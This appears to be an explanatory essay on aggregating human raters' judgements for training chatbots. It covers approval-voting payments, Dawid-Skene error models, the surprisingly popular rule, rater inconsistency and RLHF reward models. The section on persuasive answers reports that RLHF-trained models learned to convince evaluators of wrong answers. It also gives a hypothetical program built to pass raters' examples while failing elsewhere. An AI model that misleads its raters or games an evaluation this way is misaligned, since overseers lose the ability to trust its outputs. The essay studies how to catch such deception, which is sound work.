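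Using more gold questions makes ticking every option less profitable. With five, the bonus for ticking everything falls to 3.5 cents. But one mistake on a gold question still wipes out the entire bonus. A worker who is 90% sure of each answer and ticks one option on all five gold questions has only a 59% chance of getting a bonus. Some honest workers will see this as unfair, and cautious ones will tick more options than they should under the formula, which is designed for workers who care only about their average earnings. If a worker values a bonus at its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk, a second option is worth ticking once its probability passes about 11%, rather than 20%. The researchers show how to adjust the payment for this, but the developer would have to know how each worker values money.

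They also describe a gentler scheme that adds up points over the gold questions. With four options and a threshold of 20%, a worker starts each gold question with 0.8 points, loses 0.2 for each option ticked and gains 1 if the right answer is among them. Ticking an option is worthwhile exactly when its probability of being right is above 20%. One mistake no longer loses the worker the whole bonus, but a worker who ticks everything still gets 62.5% of the maximum.

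Both schemes depend on gold questions, which suit some judgements about chatbot answers better than others. A developer can easily find medicine questions with known correct doses, but gold questions about which of two replies has the better tone are harder to find. Rewarding careful judgements of tone therefore takes a different kind of contract.

### What the experiments tested

Shah and colleagues ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with more than 200 workers. The tasks were to identify the language of a text, the animal in a picture and the texture in a picture. Each worker was guaranteed 10 cents and randomly assigned to one of four conditions.

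| What the worker could tick | How the bonus worked |
|---|---|
| One option | A fixed amount for each correct gold answer |
| One option, or skip the question | Reduced by each skip and lost after any wrong answer |
| Any number of options | The same whatever the answers |
| Any number of options | The formula above |

Workers first read detailed instructions and went through several examples. They evidently understood that they could tick more than one option, since they ticked two or three in more than 40% of responses.

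The payment also changed how people responded. The researchers compared the two approval conditions jointly on how many options a response contained and whether it included the correct one. The difference was statistically significant in all three experiments (p = 0.0004 for languages, 0.006 for animals and 0.00003 for textures). These figures probably overstate the certainty, because the test treated every response as independent evidence although each worker gave many. A significant joint result also doesn't show that the responses were better, only that they differed.

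Workers' comments were mostly neutral, and none were negative about the format or the payment. Shah and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and point out that workers may need months to get used to a new payment scheme.

The experiments show that workers can use the format and respond to the payment. They did not test whether pooling the workers' lists gives more accurate answers, which the paper leaves for future work.

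### Counting short lists for more

Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021) later used the same data to study accuracy in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*. They start from the idea that raters who approve fewer answers are better informed. Someone who hears a recording and ticks only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more about it than someone who also ticks Persian and Turkish. If so, a panel should give more weight to shorter lists, and it needs no other information about the raters to do this.

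They first checked whether shorter lists were more reliable. A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer just by being longer, so for each length they divided the share of lists that contained the right answer by the number of options ticked. The result is the chance that an option picked at random from a list of that length is right. If length were unrelated to knowledge, lists of two would contain the right answer twice as often as lists of one, and this figure would be the same for both. In all three tasks, it fell as the lists got longer.

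The simplest weighting gives each rater one vote, divided equally among the options they tick. If two raters tick only cheetah and three tick both leopard and jaguar, plain counting gives leopard and jaguar three ticks each and cheetah two. With divided votes, cheetah gets 2 and the others get 1.5 each, so cheetah wins.

A second weighting comes from a model like Condorcet's. Each rater considers every option separately and handles it correctly with probability $p$, which means ticking the right option or leaving a wrong one unticked. With $k$ options, a rater ticks on average

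$$p+(k-1)(1-p)=(k-1)-(k-2)p$$

of them, which is the chance of ticking the right one plus the expected number of wrong ones. Allouche and colleagues put the actual length of a rater's list on the left-hand side, solve for $p$ and give each of the rater's ticks a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With six options, as in the animal and texture tasks, the weights are as follows.

| Options ticked | Plain counting | Divided vote | Estimated $p$ | Weight from the Condorcet model |
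|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Large |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | Large and negative |

The weights in the first and last rows would be infinite, so the method keeps the estimate of $p$ slightly away from 0 and 1. The negative weights mean that when someone ticks four of the six options, each tick counts against that option. This seems wrong for a rater who has correctly ruled out two options and can't decide among the rest. The negative weights follow from the model's assumption that raters miss the right option as often as they tick any particular wrong one. But the method did worse when the researchers required $p$ to be above one half, which rules out negative weights.

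Allouche and colleagues tested the methods on panels of different sizes, using 25 samples of raters for each size. The divided vote was slightly more accurate than plain counting in all three tasks, especially with small panels. The Condorcet weights did clearly better than plain counting on animals and languages, especially with larger panels, but not on textures. They suggest that this may be because each rater's accuracy on a question is estimated from a single list.

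This is encouraging evidence that the length of a list carries useful information, but the three tasks contain only 57 questions in total. The main comparison is also between ways of counting approval lists, so it doesn't show whether the panels would have done better or worse if each rater had named only one option.

Allouche and colleagues identify two ways weighting by length can fail. A rater may tick one option with no idea of the answer, or a large group of non-experts may be wrongly confident while the experts are unsure. A payment like that of Shah and colleagues discourages blind guessing, but it can't help with false confidence, because someone who is wrongly certain also expects to earn most by ticking one option.

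False confidence seems a particular danger when raters judge chatbot answers. A rater who doesn't know the correct dose of a child's medicine may trust a fluent reply and tick only that one, while a pharmacist may notice that the dose depends on the child's weight and tick two. Giving shorter lists more weight would then favour the less informed rater. A short list may also come from a strict rater, if the instructions ask which answers are acceptable rather than which could be the best.

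It is safer to learn how each rater uses the format over many questions. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2022), in *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic*, do this for questions that may have several correct answers. They estimate two figures for each rater, the probability $p$ of ticking a correct option and the probability $q$ of ticking a wrong one, and give the rater's ticks a weight of

$$\ln\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}.$$

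A rater who is as likely to tick a wrong option as a correct one gets a weight of zero. One who ticks 95% of the correct options and half of the wrong ones gets 2.9, and one who ticks 70% of the correct options and only 10% of the wrong ones gets 3.0. The 95% rater's long lists are worth almost as much as the other's short ones because they rarely leave out a correct answer. The method doesn't need questions with known answers. It makes an initial estimate of the correct answers, uses it to estimate how often each rater ticks correct and wrong options, then uses those rates to improve the estimated answers, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

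### When plain counting is enough

If every rater must tick the same number of options, you can't learn anything about a rater from the length of their list, and counting the ticks seems the obvious method. Procaccia and Shah, in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?* (2015), asked whether it is always the best one. In their model, each rater privately ranks the candidates with some error and ticks the top few.

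Under Condorcet's model of errors, plain counting is optimal because the candidates with the most ticks are exactly those most likely to be the best, however noisy the rankings. A supposed true order conflicts with a rater's list each time it places a candidate unticked on that list above a ticked one. The fewer conflicts there are over all the lists, the more probable the lists are under that order. Swapping two candidates in the order changes the number of conflicts by the difference in their ticks, multiplied by one more than the number of candidates between them. A swap that moves the candidate with more ticks up therefore always makes the lists more probable.

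Plain counting can fall short under other kinds of error. Suppose five raters each tick two of four chatbot answers.

| Number of raters | Answers ticked |
|---|---|
| 2 | X and Y |
| 1 | W and X |
| 1 | W and Y |
| 1 | W and Z |

W, X and Y have three ticks each, so they tie under plain counting. But one of W's ticks comes from the only rater who also ticked Z. If a rater's error is measured by the number of swaps between any two answers needed to correct their ranking, X and Y are equally likely to be the best answer and W is less likely. Plain counting doesn't reflect this because it ignores which answers are ticked together. There is no such information when raters tick just one answer or all but one, and Procaccia and Shah prove that plain counting is then optimal under very mild conditions.

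They also measured how much this matters in practice, using the workers' rankings of dot pictures and sliding puzzles that Mao and colleagues had collected. They treated each worker's top two items as ticks, and compared plain counting with a method that learned from 90% of the sets how often workers ticked each possible pair, given the true order. The method then picked the item most likely to be the best in each remaining set. It was generally more accurate than plain counting, but by at most 4.5%. That gain is small for a method that needs training sets with known orders, so most developers would do well to count the ticks.

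These results are compatible with the case for weighting short lists. Counting ticks loses little when everyone ticks two options, but when raters choose how many to tick, that number may carry information. Both analyses assume that raters tick sincerely and don't consider how their ticks might affect the outcome.

### Why raters shouldn't all tick the same number

Requiring a fixed number of ticks can also make some pairs of candidates hard to order. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, study how many raters it takes to recover the full order of the candidates from ticks alone, under Condorcet's model. A rater's ticks help to order two candidates only if the rater ticked exactly one of them. Hardly anyone ticks either of the two worst candidates if everyone ticks only a few, as with plurality, and nearly everyone ticks both of the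 two best if everyone ticks most of them.

The number of raters needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of candidates, no matter what fixed number of ticks each rater gets. With fifty candidates and raters whose underlying accuracy on each pair is 75%, the lower bound in the proof is about 70 billion raters for a 75% chance of getting the full order right. More accurate raters increase the number needed, because their lists are more alike. If nobody made mistakes, every list would be the same, and no number of lists would reveal the order of the candidates on them.

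The remedy is to ask each rater to approve a set number of candidates, chosen at random between one and one fewer than the total. Raters who approve one candidate help identify the best, those who approve two help separate the best two from the rest, and so on down the order. The number of raters needed then grows only polynomially. In simulations with fifty candidates, recovering the full order 90% of the time took 250 raters at 95% accuracy, 800 at 75%, and 2,250 at 60%.

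A developer who wants only the best candidate doesn't need the full order, but asking for too many ticks can still make the best candidate hard to identify. Suppose raters with an accuracy of 75% must each tick eight of twenty answers. By another bound in the proof, fewer than one list in a thousand will contain only one of the two best answers, so the panel will learn almost nothing about which of them is better. EteRNA's players may approve up to eight designs, which makes sense because the laboratory synthesises several. A developer choosing a single answer would do better to ask for one or two ticks, or to let raters decide how many to use but penalise them for extra ticks.

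## Correcting the count when raters differ in skill or share a mistake

Counting every vote equally makes sense when raters are about equally good, but often they aren't. Suppose three raters choose between two chatbot answers. One is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9\cdot0.6\cdot0.6+2\,(0.9\cdot0.6\cdot0.4)+0.1\cdot0.6\cdot0.6=0.792.$$

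So the panel is right 79.2% of the time, less often than its best member alone, because the two weaker raters sometimes outvote the best one.

A developer who knew these accuracies could weight the votes. A rater with accuracy $p$ names the right answer $p/(1-p)$ times as often as the wrong one. Independent reports multiply, so if both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are the product of these ratios for the raters who chose A, divided by the product for those who chose B. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and each vote then has a weight of

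$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

No other way of combining independent votes picks the right answer more often. (Allouche and colleagues gave approval ticks the same weight.) Here the best rater's vote has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41, so the two weaker raters can't outvote the best one, and the panel is right 90% of the time. Six raters with 60% accuracy would all have to vote the other way to overturn that one vote. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero.

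In that panel, weighting only stops the weaker raters from lowering the panel's accuracy, but in others it makes the panel more accurate than any single rater. For example, if five raters have accuracies of 90%, 80%, 80%, 60% and 60%, a simple majority is right 89.6% of the time and the weighted vote 93.1%.

Raters' accuracies are hard to estimate. Gold questions, whose correct answers are known, give a direct estimate, but a reliable one takes many questions. On twenty gold questions, a rater who is right 60% of the time will score 80% or better about one time in twenty. Many judgements have no gold questions at all.

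### Estimating skill from agreement

Raters' agreement with each other can reveal their accuracy even if nobody knows the right answers. If two independent raters have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on questions with two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate $a_{12}$ therefore satisfies

$$2a_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

One agreement rate isn't enough to find two accuracies. Two raters who agree on 58% of questions might be right 90% and 60% of the time, or both might be right 70% of the time. A third rater settles it, because three raters form three pairs. In the panel above, the best rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and those two agree with each other on 52%. Combining the three equations gives

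$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{0.16\cdot0.16}{0.04}=0.64,$$

so $p_1$ is 90%, and the other two accuracies follow.

The calculation has a second solution, in which the raters are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. It produces the same agreement rates, so the developer has to assume that raters are right more often than wrong.

It also takes a lot of data. To distinguish a 52% agreement rate from 50% with reasonable confidence, the developer would need about 2,500 questions that both raters had answered. The developer would need far fewer for more accurate raters, because their agreement rates are further from 50%.

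### The anaesthetists

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the general problem, in which there may be more than two possible answers and raters may make different kinds of error. In their data, which had no answer key, five anaesthetists working from a standard form used a four-point scale to grade 45 patients' fitness for an operation. One anaesthetist graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven grades.

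Their model describes each rater with a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each reported grade for each true grade. This matters when a rater errs mainly in one direction, because a single accuracy figure would give the rater's "harmful" and "harmless" reports the same weight. Suppose a lenient rater labels 60% of harmful chatbot answers as harmful, but only 5% of harmless ones. A report of "harmful" from this rater multiplies the odds that the answer is harmful by 12, while a report of "harmless" divides them by only about 2.4.

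Dawid and Skene estimated the true grades and the error tables together with the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which alternates between two calculations.

1. Start with a provisional probability for each patient's true grade, such as the share of raters who gave it. A patient with five grades of 1 and two grades of 2 starts at 71% for grade 1 and 29% for grade 2.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of patients and work out each rater's error table. The patient above counts as 0.71 of a grade-1 patient and 0.29 of a grade-2 patient. Do the same to find how common each true grade is.
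3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each true grade for each patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, let $\pi_k$ be the share of patients whose true grade is $k$, and let $\theta_{j,k,y}$ be the probability that rater $j$ reports grade $y$ when the truth is $k$. If $y_{ij}$ is the grade that rater $j$ gave patient $i$, then

$$\Pr(\text{true grade of }i\text{ is }k)=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m\prod_j\theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}.$$

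The numerator is the probability that a patient has grade $k$ and receives these reports, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two equally common answers and a single accuracy for each rater, the formula reduces to the weighted vote.

In the three-person panel, all three raters will on average agree on 34 out of 100 questions. The best rater will be the odd one out on 18, and each of the others on 24. Starting from the shares of votes, step 2 of the algorithm gives accuracies of 72%, 70% and 70%. The best rater is slightly ahead because the others outvote that rater less often. Step 3 therefore gives the best rater's vote a little more weight, which raises that rater's estimated accuracy in the next round. By the tenth round, the estimates are about 76%, 64% and 64%. Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure" in their summary, and here the estimates need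 a few hundred rounds to come within a percentage point of the true figures, partly because two of the raters are so weak.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reanalysed the anaesthetists' grades with a modern version of the model. They estimated that when a patient's true grade was 1, the first anaesthetist had an 86% chance of giving the correct grade and a 10% chance of giving grade 2. When any of the five anaesthetists made an error, it was usually by one grade. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model left almost no doubt about the true grade. The third patient was an exception, with a 60% chance of being grade 2 and a 40% chance of being grade 1.

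These probabilities may be too close to 0 or 1. The model treats the first anaesthetist's three gradings as independent evidence, but someone who misreads a form once may misread it the same way a few weeks later. All five anaesthetists also worked from the same form, so if it left out something important about a patient, they could all make the same mistake. Without an answer key, the data can't show how often either happened.

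The method used to estimate raters' error rates also affects how certain the results appear. The EM algorithm searches for the single best set of error rates, and with few gradings it often estimates rates of exactly zero or one. A rater who happened never to confuse two grades then appears incapable of doing so. Pullin and colleagues instead average over many plausible sets of error rates. They also start from a weak assumption that raters are right 60% of the time, which carries about as much weight as eight earlier gradings. Their results were more uncertain than those from EM, but the broad conclusions were the same.

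### When most raters are wrong together

The method needs several raters per item and many items per rater. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer, which fails when raters share a weakness.

Suppose a panel has one pharmacist and four raters who always prefer the better-written answer. On 70% of questions the better-written answer is also correct, and all five choose it. On the other 30% it is wrong, and only the pharmacist chooses correctly, so the true accuracies are 100% for the pharmacist and 70% for the others. Because the four always agree with each other and the pharmacist agrees with them 70% of the time, the most likely explanation under Dawid and Skene's model is that the four are always right and the pharmacist is right 70% of the time. These estimates reverse the true accuracies, so the weighted vote is wrong on the same questions as the simple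 majority. More questions would make the wrong estimates look more certain.

Pullin and colleagues give another example of the same problem, in which five dentists judged from X-rays whether each tooth had a cavity. On 789 teeth, the first four dentists agreed and the fifth disagreed. The fifth may have been careless or may have noticed something the others missed. The agreement among the other four is evidence for carelessness, but only a closer examination of the teeth could confirm it.

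Gold questions would expose the problem if they included enough cases where the better-written answer was wrong. Without such questions, the developer needs some other information from the raters.

### Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person what the answer is and how other people will answer. The rule then picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

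The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people in the study said yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large and historically important city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who answered yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who answered no expected to be in the minority. The average predicted share of yes votes was therefore very high, and the actual share was lower. This made no the surprisingly popular answer, which is correct. The same people were also asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Yes got more votes than predicted, so the rule picked the same answer as the majority.

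To see why the predictions carry information, imagine two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people answer yes. In the other, it isn't, but 60% still answer yes, so a majority vote gives yes in both worlds. Everybody knows these two percentages, but nobody is certain which world they live in, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is therefore above the average prediction if Philadelphia is the capital and below it if it isn't.

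Asking people how confident they are can't replace this. Prelec and colleagues construct versions of the two questions in which the votes and confidence levels are identical but the correct answers differ.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
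| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The difference comes from what people believed before they had any private information. In the Philadelphia version, everyone starts out thinking that yes is more likely to be correct and that most people will say yes whether or not it is. In the Columbia version, everyone starts out thinking that no is more likely and that only one in six people will vote yes if no is correct. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can distinguish the two cases, because the first three rows of the table are the same for both.

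Prelec and colleagues prove that, with enough people, the surprisingly popular answer is the best one given the available evidence. Their proof assumes that people reason correctly about the possible worlds and know how others would vote in each. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, theirs can be applied to a single question because it doesn't require anyone's answers to other questions.

### How well the method worked

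Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. These included questions about state capitals and general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and twentieth-century artworks that professionals and laypeople priced. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though the last difference could easily be due to chance.

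These are relative reductions, so the overall figure of 21.3% would lower a majority's errors from 20 in 100 questions to about 16.

The benefit varied with the type of question. Errors fell by 48% for state capitals, where a well-known city often misleads people, but only by 14% for general knowledge. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the general knowledge questions, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When predictions are close to an even split, the rule can rarely overturn the majority. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurélien Baillon raises the same concern. If people know nothing about others' beliefs and predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority's.

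The artworks illustrate another kind of shared mistake. Few works sell for more than \$30,000, so someone who doesn't recognise a painting can reasonably guess a lower price. But every panel member uses this same fact, and a vote counts it once per person. A typical professional had a 30% chance of placing a \$100,000 work above \$30,000, while a majority vote of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The new rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

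The rule is riskier with small panels because one rater can decide the result. Suppose four of five raters choose answer B and expect 90% of the panel to choose it, while the fifth chooses A and expects 80% to choose B. The average prediction for B is 88%, but B gets only 80% of the votes, so A wins with a single vote. This is the right result if the fifth rater is a pharmacist who has spotted a wrong dose, but if the fifth rater misread the question, the rule has overturned a correct majority. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, the rule was nearly infallible with large samples and good but imperfect with small ones.

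Raters who want a particular answer to win can also manipulate the rule by predicting that few people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments based on other people's answers.

### From one answer to a ranking

Predicting the votes becomes laborious when people rank several candidates, because few people could estimate how common each possible ranking will be. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues tested simpler questions in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (first published in 2021), comparing six formats on 720 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers.

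| Format | Worker's own answer | Prediction about other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-None | Best candidate | None |
| Top-Top | Best candidate | Most common choice |
| Top-Rank | Best candidate | Candidates in order of popularity |
| Rank-None | Full ranking | None |
| Rank-Top | Full ranking | Most common first choice |
| Rank-Rank | Full ranking | Most common ranking |

The workers judged countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Each of the 60 questions had four items and received 20 responses in each format.

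To combine the responses, the researchers considered the candidates two at a time. For each pair, they compared the share of workers who preferred X to Y with the predicted share. The workers had given orders rather than percentages, so the researchers had to convert their predictions into numbers. In one of their examples, a worker who prefers X but expects others to prefer Y counts as predicting a 35% vote for X. A worker who prefers Y and expects others to agree counts as predicting 40%. If 40% of workers prefer X and everyone expects Y to be more popular, the average prediction for X is

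$$0.4\cdot35\%+0.6\cdot40\%=38\%.$$

X's actual share is 40%, so the method places X above Y. The candidate that wins the most of these pairwise comparisons comes first.

Small changes in the conversion can reverse such a close result. With 40% and 45% in place of 35% and 40%, the average prediction would be 43% and Y would win. Hosseini and colleagues chose the conversion figures by trying many values on 15 questions with known answers, so a developer would still need some gold questions, which the original method does not need. The reported errors are averages over all 60 questions, apparently including the 15 used for tuning, so they may be slightly lower than the method's error on new questions.

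The Rank-Rank format was best at recovering both the top candidate and the full order. Individual workers' answers were about as inaccurate as random guesses, but combining them with the predictions gave much lower error. With Rank-Rank responses, the method beat plurality, Borda, maximin and three other standard rules, even though those rules had three times as many votes because they used the rankings from three formats. The advantage in recovering the full order held for all three subjects, but the advantage in finding the top candidate did not hold for paintings, the hardest subject.

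Asking for more detailed predictions also helped more than asking for more detailed votes. Top-Rank did significantly better than Rank-Top, although workers spent about as long on each and found them about equally difficult. These results suggest that raters who have time for only one ranking should use it to predict other people's choices. However, the questions covered facts that many workers knew poorly. Raters who know the subject well may give more useful information when they rank the options themselves.

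### Persuasive answers from AI systems

An AI system trained on raters' approval may learn to mislead them systematically, because an answer that looks right earns the same approval as one that is right. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF had made language models better at convincing human evaluators of wrong answers. Raters with similar knowledge will probably fall for the same wrong answers, and their agreement then raises their estimated reliability under Dawid and Skene's model.

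Asking raters to predict each other's verdicts might help, depending on what they understand about each other. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that works on the examples shown to raters but fails on others. Of 100 raters, 70 approve it and 30 test it further and reject it. If those who approve expect 90% approval and those who reject expect 75%, the average prediction is 85.5%. Actual approval is 70%, so the surprisingly popular verdict is that the program is wrong. But if the raters have no idea what others will think and all predict 60%, approval is higher than predicted and the rule accepts the faulty program.

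The second possibility seems quite likely for new material. People have some sense of what others believe about Philadelphia, but they may have no idea what others would think of two long answers that nobody has seen before. The method seems most promising when raters who catch an error can also see why others would miss it, as a programmer might after finding a bug that appears only in unusual cases. Prelec's and Hosseini's experiments didn't include AI outputs, so this would need testing on answers with known errors.

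### Inconsistent raters and milder judgements

Another possible correction is to give less weight to raters who contradict themselves. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in two sets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. People in PRISM scored chatbot answers and sometimes saw the same answer more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

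In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and another such request 0. These judgements depend partly on wording, but it is hard to know from only three pairs how common this is for other requests.

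The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave ratings 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Including them therefore makes the panel's verdict milder, and averaging over more raters would not remove this shift as it would random noise.

The paper reports that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. In the test described in its appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the majority label changed for 17 requests when they used only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They would fit if there were about 150 requests and the percentage combined both comparisons,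 in which case removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the labels.

It is also uncertain whether the changed labels are better. For this comparison, the researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than asking people to rate the same request twice. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random groups of that person's ratings. A ratio close to 1 means the theme made little difference to the ratings. A careless rater could get that ratio, but so could a careful one who finds some questions about privacy harmless and others dangerous. Someone who rates everything about privacy as very harmful would appear consistent. Part of the link between consistency and severity may therefore come from the measure itself.

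Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting these raters would produce a better reward model. They found that age, education, political views and other characteristics barely predicted inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it by asking raters about themselves.

Repeating some items is a more direct check. The paper recommends that 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In its example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds \$250 to a budget of \$5,000. Repeats would catch the person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, but not a rater who is misled by the same persuasive answer every time.

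## Pairwise comparisons in the training of language models

Dawid and Skene's method requires several reports on each item, and the surprisingly popular rule requires many people to answer the same question. Developers who train language models on human judgements usually have only one report per item, so they have to pool the reports within the scoring model, called the *reward model*.

### From a prompt to a trained model

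Two projects from 2022 show in detail how this works. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

1. The researchers gathered prompts, mostly from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Raters wrote the rest.
2. Raters wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
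3. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine answers from the model.
4. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained the reward model to predict which answer in a pair the rater had preferred. Four answers give 6 pairs, and nine give 36.
5. The model from step 2 answered about 31,000 prompts with no rater involved. The reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm adjusted the model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

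Step 5 produces the trained policy. During training, raters judged only individual answers. They later compared the policy's answers with those of other models.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. It chose them partly for how well they recognised and handled sensitive prompts, and partly for how often they agreed with the researchers. The researchers trained them, gave them detailed instructions and took their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one raters later used to evaluate the results.

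In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic's raters compared responses during conversations with a model. A rater wrote a message, saw two responses, picked the more helpful one and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one from each pair. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

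Bai and colleagues also selected raters differently. About 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk produced some 80% of the data, and the researchers judged these workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and didn't filter anyone by the quality of their choices. Raters could say how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the others equally.

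It is hard to say how much of this work people still do in 2026. In 2025, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, and Xiao, Shi and colleagues, in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, still called RLHF the dominant way to align language models with human preferences. But some researchers now let AI models do much of the comparing. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assess paintings using its own comparisons, because expert labels are expensive in the quantities training requires, and kept the human experts for testing it.

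### What agreement between raters measures

Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each because of the cost. When several raters judge the same pairs, projects usually report how often they agree. Two raters who choose at random between two outputs agree half the time.

Raters compared summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and chatbot responses in *Safe RLHF* (2023). *HREF* (2024) used 16 raters with university degrees who had correctly judged at least nine out of ten easy pairs in a test.

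| Project | Whose judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Raters with researchers | About 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with each other, on one overall preference | 61.65% |
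| *HREF* | Raters with each other, by type of task | 59.5% to 74.3% |

If every pair has one better answer and raters err independently, two raters who agree on 72.6% of pairs are each right about 84% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they are right less often. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful", but found that the raters often preferred responses with broken web links.

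The summaries show that agreement can also understate accuracy. One rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. This gain may be larger than it looks, because the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If everyone's errors were independent, these rates would imply an accuracy of about 82% for a single rater, 84% for a researcher and 92% for the majority of three raters. That majority would then agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. Even a panel that was always right would agree with one researcher only 84% of the time.

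Raters also agree more when they judge one quality at a time. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when raters judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference. Their agreement with the researchers rose too. This supports Coyne's proposal to split the task into separate judgements. Splitting the task presumably didn't give raters more knowledge of the subject matter, so the higher agreement is weak evidence that they spotted more errors.

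Agreement with human raters is also hard to interpret when the judge is an AI. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers scored 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five workers per response. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.320, while the agreement of OpenAI's o3 with the workers' average was 0.583. The researchers took this as support for using AI judges, but noted that crowd workers' scores are not ground truth. A judge can match the average well because it is accurate, or because it makes the average person's mistakes more consistently than any one person does. When the researchers read the disagreements, they tended to side with o3. This check is more informative than the agreement score but less systematic.

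### Pooling inside the reward model

The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt a score $r(y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}=\sigma\bigl(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

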